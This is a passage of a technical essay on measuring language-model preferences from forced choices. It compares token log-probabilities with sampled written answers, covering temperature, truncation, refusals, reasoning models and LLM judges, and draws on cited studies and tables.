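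The main test used 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options shuffled and using greedy decoding. The instructions ranged from a plain request to select one option to an order to start with a single letter. The researchers trained a classifier on about a thousand hand-labelled examples to interpret the written replies, and it agreed with human labels 99% of the time. Searching the text for a letter and a full stop was right only 55% of the time, so counting written answers can also introduce errors.

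For Llama 2, the share of mismatches fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Model | Mismatches on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
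| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The differences in accuracy are much smaller than the mismatch rates, because many mismatches swap one wrong answer for another or cancel out across questions. Similarly, in a preference study, two methods could produce similar average scores for a model while disagreeing about many individual pairs, which are the data that a utility fit uses.

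Many mismatches between the most probable label and the written answer came from replies that opened with a phrase such as "Sure!". In those cases, the label with the highest log-probability was only the most likely of the answer letters, and the model would rarely have written any of them at that position. Refusals caused another large share of the mismatches. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatches in most models.

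An example in the prompt could also distort the first-token probabilities. When the instruction included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method picked C for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction just asked for a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. In this case, the first-token probabilities mostly reflected the model's tendency to copy the example.

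Wang and colleagues also report that in five of the six models, written answers changed less than first-token answers when the options were shuffled. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, finds written answers more robust to other changes in the prompt. But in Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its text, written and first-token answers were about equally robust. Refusals probably explain part of the original result. Llama 2 7B refused up to half of the survey questions, and a model that always refuses gives the same answer however the options are ordered.

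### Probability outside the labels

A short formula shows how far the two methods can disagree. Let m be the probability that a reply begins with something other than a label, and let q be A's share of the probability on the labels. Let r be A's share among the replies that begin some other way but eventually choose A or B. If an opening letter settles the answer and no reply is a refusal, A's share of all written answers is

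(1 − m) q + m r

The written share differs from the first-token share q by m × |r − q|, which is at most m. If a model puts 99.9% of its probability on the labels, the two shares can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

In the portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster found that most of their open-weight models put at least 99.6% of the probability on the labels. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, with 90.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 75.8%. If Llama 3.1 70B has a logit gap of 2 between two portfolios, q is 88%. With m at 24.2%, the written share could then be anywhere from 67% to 91%, and its log-odds from 0.7 to 2.3.

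The actual disagreement may be much smaller. Buchanan and Foster mention that some models put formatting characters such as asterisks before a label. If most of the missing probability is on asterisks, and the letter after them has nearly the same odds as it would without them, r will be close to q and the two methods will nearly agree. A researcher can check by adding the asterisks to the prompt and reading the next-token probabilities.

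More recent models often put very little probability on tokens other than the answer labels. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse and read the probabilities of "1" and "2". They ran all five models without reasoning because they could not extract token probabilities after a model had reasoned.

| Model | Most likely tokens returned | Average probability on the two labels |
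|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 99.99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 99.99% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 99.99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 98.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | All | 98.4% |

The mismatches of 2024 have almost disappeared for prompts like these, but even a small m matters for strong preferences. If q is 99% and m is 1.6%, as in Llama 4, the log-odds of the written answers could be between 3.6 and 4.6.

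When little probability falls on the expected answer tokens, the measurement method can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares ways of installing beliefs in models and measures how likely a model is to treat an entity as real. Because the expected answer tokens received little probability, the researchers repeated the measurement by sampling replies at a high temperature and having another language model grade them. One installation method, GRAFT, kept its advantage over the alternative. But in a Qwen model, sampling widened GRAFT's measured belief gap by 19.4 percentage points and the alternative's by 8.8, so reporting only log-probabilities would have understated GRAFT's advantage.

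### Refusals and labels with several tokens

A refusal increases m without producing an A or a B. Researchers usually discard refusals and compute the odds from the remaining answers, which is safe only if the refusals are unrelated to the preference. Suppose that in 100 runs a model answers A 40 times, answers B 10 times and refuses 50 times. The log-odds of the usable answers are 1.39. If the 50 refusals would otherwise have been 20 As and 30 Bs, the full count would have been 60 to 40, with log-odds of 0.41.

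First-token probabilities always give a result, even for a question the model never answers. This is a serious flaw for predicting the model's behaviour, but it may be acceptable for estimating preferences, as long as the paper reports the refusal rate and describes the result as the odds between the answer letters, given that the reply starts with one of them.

A label can also correspond to more than one token. Many vocabularies contain both "A" and "A" with a leading space, and a model may split its probability between them. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for the same label before computing the gap. In logits, the combined score of a label is

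T log Σ_r exp(u_r / T)

where the sum runs over its tokens. Suppose the two versions of "A" have logits of 3 and 1, and the only token for "B" has a logit of 2. At T = 1, the combined score for A is 3.13 and the gap is 1.13. A researcher who looked only at the wrong version of "A" would get a gap of −1 and conclude that the model prefers B.

Adding up the probabilities of a label's tokens also makes the gap depend slightly on temperature, even after multiplying the log-odds by T. At T = 2 in this example, the combined score for A is 3.63 and the gap is 1.63. The rule that log-odds are proportional to 1/T is exact only when each label has one token.

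Answers longer than one token are harder to handle. If the options are "New York" and "New Jersey", the first token is the same for both, so its probability doesn't distinguish between them. The researcher would have to multiply the probabilities of each option's successive tokens, but many interfaces return token probabilities only for text the model produced.

### Truncated sampling

Many programs remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. Both methods set the probabilities of the removed tokens to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

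Suppose A has a probability of 96% and B has 4%, a logit gap of 3.2. With top-p set to 0.95, A alone reaches the threshold, so B is removed. The model then answers A in every run, and the estimated gap is infinite however many samples the researcher collects. If the split were 94 to 6, a gap of 2.8, both options would survive and the samples would give the correct gap. A top-p of 0.95 therefore makes every two-option gap above 2.9 look infinite.

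Truncation can also make temperature seem to act suddenly, because software commonly applies temperature before truncating. With a gap of 2 and top-p at 0.95, the model picks the preferred option 88% of the time at T = 1 and 95% at T = 0.7. At T = 0.5, truncation raises the rate from 98% to 100%.

Top-k sampling can hide weaker preferences too. If "A" has 60% of the probability, "The" has 25% and "B" has 15%, setting k to 2 prevents B from being sampled, although the logit gap between A and B is only 1.4. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 because truncation would break the equivalence between softmax sampling and the logit model. Researchers who sample should also set top-p to 1, turn off top-k where they can, and report both settings.

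Interfaces that report log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens cause a milder problem. If B is missing from a list of five, its probability is no higher than the fifth token's. With A at 99% and the fifth token at 0.05%, the log-probability gap between A and B is at least 7.6. The researcher can use this as a lower limit in the analysis, whereas treating the missing probability as zero would again make the gap infinite.

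### What interfaces report

Access to log-probabilities depends on the provider and sometimes on how the request is routed. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing models' texts, reports that they are available for Google's Gemini 2.0 and later, OpenAI's models, and some open-weight models hosted by Fireworks and Together. It also reports that OpenRouter passes them on for OpenAI's models but not for the others it serves. Wasson and colleagues left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities.

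Buchanan and Foster count OpenAI among the developers that hide their models' internal computation, and they estimated GPT-4o's preferences from sampled answers. Wasson and colleagues, however, obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.2 in early 2026 with reasoning turned off. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI returns log-probabilities for the top tokens in some models and settings but never the raw logits. Log-probabilities at T = 1 are enough for preference research.

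At temperatures other than 1, the reported log-probabilities depend on whether the interface computes them before or after dividing the logits by T. If the logits of two answers differ by 2 and T = 0.5, the reported log-probabilities differ by 2 when computed before the division and by 4 when computed after it. Assuming the wrong order therefore doubles or halves the estimated preference. Wasson and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the temperature to 1, where both calculations give the same number. A researcher who needs another setting can find out which order the interface uses by sending the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5. If the reported difference doubles at T = 0.5, the interface computes the log-probabilities after the division.

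### Why identical requests can give different answers

Even at temperature zero, repeated requests do not always produce the same answer, partly because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1001. A language model performs a huge number of such sums, and the order can change with the hardware or with the number of other requests the server is processing.

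The resulting shifts in the logits are usually small, so in one-token answers they matter mainly near ties. A shift of 0.02 can reverse a greedy choice when the top two logits differ by 0.01, but not when they differ by 2. This fits the film study, where the few answers that changed at temperature zero mostly compared films of similar fitted strength. In a long reply, one changed token alters the context for every later token, so small shifts can lead to an entirely different text and sometimes a different final choice.

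The same irregularities affect log-probabilities. Wasson and colleagues state that an identical prompt returns identical values every time. This is true of a fixed calculation but may not hold for a commercial service. Repeating a sample of the requests is an easy way to check. If the values differ, averaging the gaps over several calls gives a better estimate, and the spread of the gaps shows how precise it is. A large spread suggests a cause other than rounding, such as the provider switching between versions of the model.

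### Dice, coins and survey answers

Researchers have also compared token probabilities with known chances and with the opinions of real people. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip coins, roll dice and make other random choices. They used two versions of each prompt, one of which explicitly asked for a fair or random result, and collected five answers to each version. Both models answered "heads" every time. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of about 99.9%, a logit gap of about 7, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. Few people would interpret this as a strong preference for heads, so large logit gaps can occur where preference seems to play no part.

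Both models also answered 4 in all ten dice runs. GPT-4.1 gave that answer an average probability of 96% in one version and 92% in the other, which makes ten 4s about 55% likely. For DeepSeek, the averages were only 30% and 59%, so ten 4s would happen about once in 5,600 attempts. Differences in probability between runs can't explain this result, because for a given average, five 4s in one version are most likely when the probability is the same in every run.

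The reported probabilities and the samples therefore probably came from different distributions. Toney-Wails and Wails left the sampling settings at their defaults, so the provider may have used a lower temperature or truncation that the reported values did not reflect. They also call the model DeepSeek-Chat but give its version as R1-0528, which is a reasoning model. Alternatively, the reported probability may belong to a different token of the reply. They could have distinguished these explanations by fixing the settings and recording the probability of every token.

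Some of the strongest advice against log-probabilities comes from survey research, but that research aims to predict people. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked models to represent the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. They compared the log-probabilities of the options with two kinds of written output. The model either wrote a sequence of 30 letters to represent 30 respondents or stated the percentage for each option, which they call verbalising. The table shows the average share of probability that would have to move between options to match the real group, so lower is better.

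| Model | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities after temperature scaling | 30 letters | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363, better than any of the unscaled log-probabilities. Adjusting the temperature removed most of the disadvantage for the two OpenAI models, so their main problem was that they concentrated too much probability on a few options. It helped Llama much less. But a high enough temperature would have made Llama's probabilities nearly uniform and brought its score to about 0.363, so the temperature that Meister and colleagues used for it seems to have been too low for these questions.

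The model generates each of the 30 letters based on the ones before it, so it can balance the sequence to resemble a group's answers. Thirty separate one-letter answers at T = 1 would instead follow the log-probabilities and match people just as badly. These results therefore show that asking for a group of answers produces a different distribution from asking for one answer, not that sampling is more accurate than reading log-probabilities.

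Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, reached a similar practical conclusion from a larger study, advising against methods based on token probabilities. They generated 32 million answers with ten open-weight models, using eight methods to predict how particular Americans and Germans would vote or answer attitude questions. The method that usually predicted individuals best made the model fill in a short structured form that allowed only valid options. In models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, its answers were also more stable when the options were reversed or relabelled, with an agreement score of 0.74 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.27 for first-token probabilities.

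This comparison also changes more than the readout, because the form puts several characters before the answer and excludes invalid tokens. Researchers could stop the model at the same point in the form and read the log-probabilities of the permitted options, which would combine the better prompt with the more precise measurement. Ahnert and colleagues tried something similar by reading the probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is", but this improved predictions of individuals on only some of the surveys.

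*D-Models and E-Models* (2026) observes that research on log-probabilities seldom connects token probabilities with the probabilities of task-level outcomes. More studies that compare the two on identical prompts and settings would be useful, since much of the existing evidence comes from comparisons that also change the prompt.

### Choosing a readout

When log-probabilities are available, they are better than written answers for estimating utilities or trade-off ratios from forced choices. The researcher should read them at T = 1 with the options in both orders, add up the probabilities of the tokens for each label, and report how much probability falls on other tokens. If that is more than a few per cent, a better prompt or a fixed opening to the answer may reduce it. If neither does, the result describes a reply that the model might rarely give.

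A small sample can test whether the answer-token probabilities match the model's written answers. If the probabilities predict that the model will choose an option 88% of the time, the option's share in 200 one-letter answers should be within about 4.5 percentage points of that 95% of the time. A larger difference on several prompts would suggest truncation, a different temperature or answers that begin with other tokens. Twenty prompts take 4,000 short calls, far fewer than estimating hundreds of large gaps by sampling.

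To predict what users will see, researchers should collect written answers with the product's own prompt and sampling settings, and count refusals as a separate outcome. These answers will include the effects of truncation, as they do for users. If the settings remove B whenever A's probability reaches 95%, users won't see B in those cases, even though the model gives it some probability. The same data would be a poor basis for a utility scale.

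If a study needs only an ordering, modest samples can do nearly as well as log-probabilities, except for close pairs. For estimating people's opinions, stated percentages or a structured form have worked better, but neither measures the model's own preferences.

Even exact log-probabilities don't solve the problem of scale. Wasson and colleagues used twelve sets of paired acts to test whether each model's choices fitted a single ranking of seven moral principles. DeepSeek's majority choices fitted one in nine sets. A stricter test also required every choice to have a probability of at least 90%, which means a logit gap of at least 2.2 at T = 1, and DeepSeek passed it in none. Multiplying all of DeepSeek's gaps by a large enough number would let it pass in those nine sets without changing any ranking, barring exact ties. GPT-5.2, which passed the stricter test in six sets, may therefore have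 firmer moral rankings or just a sharper output distribution.

Exact probabilities also do not remove position bias. Wasson and colleagues compared the two presentation orders for each of the five models at six levels of severity. In 26 of these 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or how the choices failed to form a ranking.

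## Models that reason before they choose

For a model that answers immediately, the log-probability of the answer token is the most precise measure of a forced choice. Many current models reason in writing first, often hidden from the user and sometimes for thousands of tokens. This reasoning has usually settled the choice before the model reaches the answer token, so the token's probability is a poor measure of how strong the preference is. This problem differs from the first-token mismatch in older chat models, which occurred because replies opened with words such as "Sure!".

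### A sum over reasoning texts

Let c be a reasoning text. The model writes c with probability P(c) and then answers A with probability P(A | c), so its overall probability of answering A is

P(A) = Σ_c P(c) P(A | c)

The sum runs over every text the model could write. A real model has too many possible texts to compute the sum exactly, but a researcher can estimate it by running the prompt repeatedly.

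Suppose a model chooses between an extra library hour (A) and no change (B). In 80% of its texts it concludes that the hour is better and then answers A with probability 0.999. In the other 20% it concludes the opposite and answers A with probability 0.001. Then

P(A) = 0.8 × 0.999 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.7994

which gives log-odds of about 1.4. A researcher who counts the answers from many runs will get close to this number. A researcher who runs the prompt once and reads the answer token will get log-odds of 6.9 four times in five, and −6.9 otherwise. The 6.9 measures how reliably the answer agrees with the text. If the 0.999 rose to 0.9999, the reading from a single run would rise to 9.2, while the model would still choose the hour 80% of the time.

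Averaging over several runs works for answer probabilities but not for log-odds. The average probability approaches 0.80, which is correct. The average log-odds approaches 0.8 × 6.9 − 0.2 × 6.9, or 4.1, which does not correspond to how often the model chooses either option. For position bias, the advice was the opposite, to average log-odds. A researcher who faces both problems should average the probabilities over reasoning texts within each option order, convert the two averages to log-odds, and then average those. This assumes that position bias still adds a constant to the log-odds.

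Log-probabilities also save very few runs when a model reasons. The variance of a single answer has two parts:

P(A)(1 − P(A)) = average of P(A | c)(1 − P(A | c)) + variance of P(A | c) between texts

In the example, this is 0.160 = 0.001 + 0.159. Reading the answer probability instead of counting letters removes only the 0.001, and the 0.159 shrinks only with more texts.

Summing over reasoning texts can also break the link between utility and log-odds. If the 20% of texts that end in rejecting the extra hour all do so because the library should save its money, whatever it could buy, then the model will still choose the offer 80% of the time when it improves from one extra hour to three. If the model answered directly and the offer's utility tripled, the log-odds would rise from 1.4 to 4.2 and the share to 98%. Reasoning texts that rest on different considerations therefore act much like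 the multiple orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted.

### Temperature at every token

When a model answers directly, the temperature T divides a single logit gap, but when it reasons first, T divides the logits at every token and so changes which texts the model is likely to write. The share of A answers can then rise, fall or stay the same, even in a simple case where the first word of the text settles the conclusion and the model always answers accordingly.

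| Possible first words at T = 1 | Share of A at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading to A (80%), one leading to B (20%) | 94% | 80% | 67% |
| Three leading to A (25% each), one leading to B (25%) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Three leading to A (20% each), one leading to B (40%) | 43% | 60% | 68% |

With two possible first words, the log-odds are proportional to 1/T, as for a direct answer. With four equally likely first words, the log-odds are 1.1 at every temperature. The usual correction, multiplying by T, would then give estimates of 0.55, 1.1 and 2.2 at T = 0.5, 1 and 2 for the same preference. In the last row, most texts favour A at T = 1, but the most likely first word leads to B. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts the majority to B, and at T = 0 the model always answers B.

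That reversal is a problem for trade-off ratios, which temperature cannot affect in direct answers apart from small complications such as labels with several tokens. Suppose the model compares the extra hour with N new books. Three first words lead to the hour and have equal logits. One leads to the books, and its logit exceeds theirs by ln(N/10). The model is indifferent when the single word is as likely as the other three together, which happens when

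N = 10 × 3^T

So one hour is worth 30 books at T = 1, about 17 at T = 0.5 and 90 at T = 2. The point of indifference moves with temperature, although the logits for every first word stay the same.

Real reasoning texts have many points where the argument could change direction, and the algebra can't predict which of these patterns a given model will follow.

### Judges that explain their verdict first

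Some of the best evidence on answer probabilities after reasoning comes from models that grade other models' answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four such judges on answer pairs for which people's preferences are known. They used the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges either gave a verdict immediately or wrote a brief explanation first. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the possible verdicts at T = 1 and, for two of the judges, reported the average standard deviation of these distributions. The table shows the RewardBench results, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

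| Judge | Task | Immediate verdict | After an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Score one answer from 1 to 9 | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | Score both answers together | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4o | Pick the better answer | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score one answer from 1 to 9 | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score both answers together | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pick the better answer | 0.318 | 0.215 |

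The distributions were narrower after an explanation in every case, and also on MT-Bench. When the judge picks the better of two answers, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of either verdict. If every pair had the average spread, GPT-4o's typical logit gap would have grown from 5.5 to about 12, and Llama's from 2.0 to 3.0. GPT-4o's gap would be 2.7 times Llama's without explanations and about four times Llama's with them, so a comparison of how strongly the two judges prefer one answer would depend on whether they explained themselves first.

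Wang, Zhang and Choi attribute the narrowing to the judge's commitment to one line of reasoning. They generated one explanation per prompt by greedy decoding, so they measured the spread of verdicts after a single explanation, not across many. In the library example, the standard deviation is 0.03 after any single text but 0.40 over all texts. A judge could give a near-certain verdict in every run and still reverse it in one run out of five, so their result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges more consistent from run to run.

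The narrowing discarded useful information. When Llama scored RewardBench answers one at a time, comparing their probability-weighted average scores matched people's preferences in 79.3% of cases if it scored immediately and 72.7% if it wrote an explanation first. With only the most likely score, the figures were much closer, at 72.2% and 69.6%. The probabilities behind Llama's immediate scores apparently reflected slight preferences that agreed with people's, and many of these disappeared once it had written an explanation.

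Explanations also changed which answers the judges preferred. When Llama picked the better of two answers, its accuracy was 74.2% with explanations and 68.6% without, so sharpening can't be the only effect.

Answer probabilities can still be useful after a model has reasoned. In one test, Llama wrote an explanation and then chose between two answers or declared a tie, once in each order. Taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict gave 73.1%. The size of the probabilities helped to resolve conflicts between the two orders. This was a small model whose verdicts stayed fairly uncertain after reasoning, so the probabilities may be less useful in models that become nearly certain.

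### Whether reasoning changes the choice itself

For many value questions, reasoning seems to leave most choices unchanged. Didenko and colleagues turned on reasoning in five of the models they had tested with GYROval, the benchmark whose rankings also barely changed with temperature. The models were Grok 4 Fast, Mistral Medium 3.1 and three Russian models. Between 90% and 97% of their choices were the same as without reasoning. The differences probably exceed ordinary variation between runs, because at temperature zero the models tested on the benchmark typically repeated their answers about 99.5% of the time.

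Didenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not meaningfully alter the value profiles. This is reasonable for individual choices, but the effect on average scores depends on the direction of the changes. If 10% of a model's answers moved towards the same end of a scale, its score would shift by 10 percentage points. The twenty models' scores span only 29 points, so such a shift could change a model's rank considerably. The study does not rank the models with reasoning on. Agreement between choices also can't show whether the size of the log-odds changed, since a model whose log-odds rose from 1 to 7 would usually give the same answer.

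They also trained a classifier to predict the final choice from a numerical summary of the reasoning text. It was right 85% of the time, or 81% with both choices weighted equally. This is consistent with the text largely determining the choice. However, part of that accuracy may come from identifying the scenario, because different models often make the same choice in a given scenario whatever reasoning they write.

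Longer answers can change a model's apparent values much more. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short answers with lists of arguments. They tested five families of open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, before and after post-training. Their main source was 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each offering two actions linked to values such as honesty or privacy. For the short answers, the model picked an action. A rating system designed for team games then estimated the strength of each of 301 values, treating the values behind the chosen action as the winning team.

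In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. The scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, though post-training improved their agreement somewhat. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with lists of 5.

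A uniform change of scale can't explain these weak correlations, because correlation doesn't depend on units. But part of the disagreement is probably noise. When Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.9, the answers from one of the models, OLMo, were inconsistent with each other.

Their scoring rule also favors values that appear often. If a list has ten arguments in random order, a value that appears in only one of them has an average position of 0.55, on a scale where the last argument is 1. A value that appears in three of them first appears at 0.275 on average, so it would seem much more important.

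The study is also only indirect evidence about reasoning models, because the long answers listed arguments and did not lead to a choice. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a longer answer expresses the same preferences on a different scale.

### Fixed temperatures and missing log-probabilities

Several leading models no longer allow the measurements that work for direct answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature and top-p. It also lacks the "none" setting that turns reasoning off in some earlier models.

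Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and says that thinking, Anthropic's term for reasoning, cannot be turned off. The comparison of current models in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation also lists thinking as always on for Claude Opus 5.5, but not for Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5. Wasson and colleagues found that Anthropic does not provide log-probabilities.

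Earlier models had similar limits, although many of them could also answer without reasoning first. According to a users' table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none". Users in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though one user obtained some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. For earlier Claude models, users cannot change the temperature while thinking is on, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* documentation.

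A forced-choice prompt can also hide a model's reasoning. A researcher who tells Claude Fable 5.2 to reply with only A or B sees one letter, but the model may have written a long text first. Anthropic reports that, at medium effort or above, telling the model to answer without deliberating does not stop it from thinking. The amount of thinking varies from prompt to prompt, so a set of answers may mix quick choices with long deliberations. A researcher who limits replies to a few tokens may get no answer, because thinking counts towards the limit.

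Researchers can't analyse the hidden texts either, because Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 never return their raw reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the user writes the beginning of the reply, so researchers can't supply a fixed opening and measure the next token.

### What researchers can still measure

With these models, repeated runs are the main way to estimate how often a model chooses each option, and they are expensive. If a model chooses an option 80% of the time, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.56 after 20 runs and 0.1 after 625. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so 625 runs cost $6.25 if each reply uses 1,000 tokens including the reasoning. For the 8,965 pairs in *Utility Engineering*, 20 runs per pair would cost about $1,800, and 625 would cost about $56,000. Researchers also need a fixed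 version of the model, because OpenAI regularly updates the model behind the name "chat-latest" and runs from different months could come from different models.

Researchers can vary the reasoning effort to get some of the information that a temperature sweep would otherwise provide. OpenAI's guide lists six levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", so a researcher can compare direct and reasoned answers from the same model. Anthropic lets users turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, all of which use thinking.

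The researcher would estimate the log-odds for the same pairs at two levels of reasoning and plot one set against the other. If the points lie on a straight line through zero, apart from sampling error, the extra reasoning has changed only the scale, and the slope gives the relative scale. Points well off the line would show that it has also changed the preferences. The fit must allow for error in both sets of estimates, or the slope will be too small. The researcher should also estimate points of indifference at each level, since reasoning can move them.

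Open-weight models allow a much more complete test. A researcher could generate 200 reasoning texts for each pair, read the answer probability after each one, and separate the variation between texts from the uncertainty at the answer token. Repeating this at several reasoning temperatures, while keeping the answer token at T = 1, would show which pattern in the first-word table the model most resembles. The researcher could also interrupt each text after every sentence, add the words that introduce the answer, and read the probabilities of A and B. If the gap between these probabilities is small until the last sentence and then jumps, the final log-probability mainly reflects the stated conclusion.

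To compare a reasoning model with one that answers directly, researchers should convert both results to choice probabilities. If a direct model has a logit gap of 1.4 at T = 1, it chooses the extra library hour 80% of the time, as the reasoning model does in the earlier example. The gap measured at the answer token would usually be 1.4 in the direct model and 6.9 in the reasoning model, a fivefold difference even though both choose the extra hour equally often. As with two direct models, equal choice probabilities do not show that the preferences are equally strong, and a reasoning model may not have a single scale factor κ.
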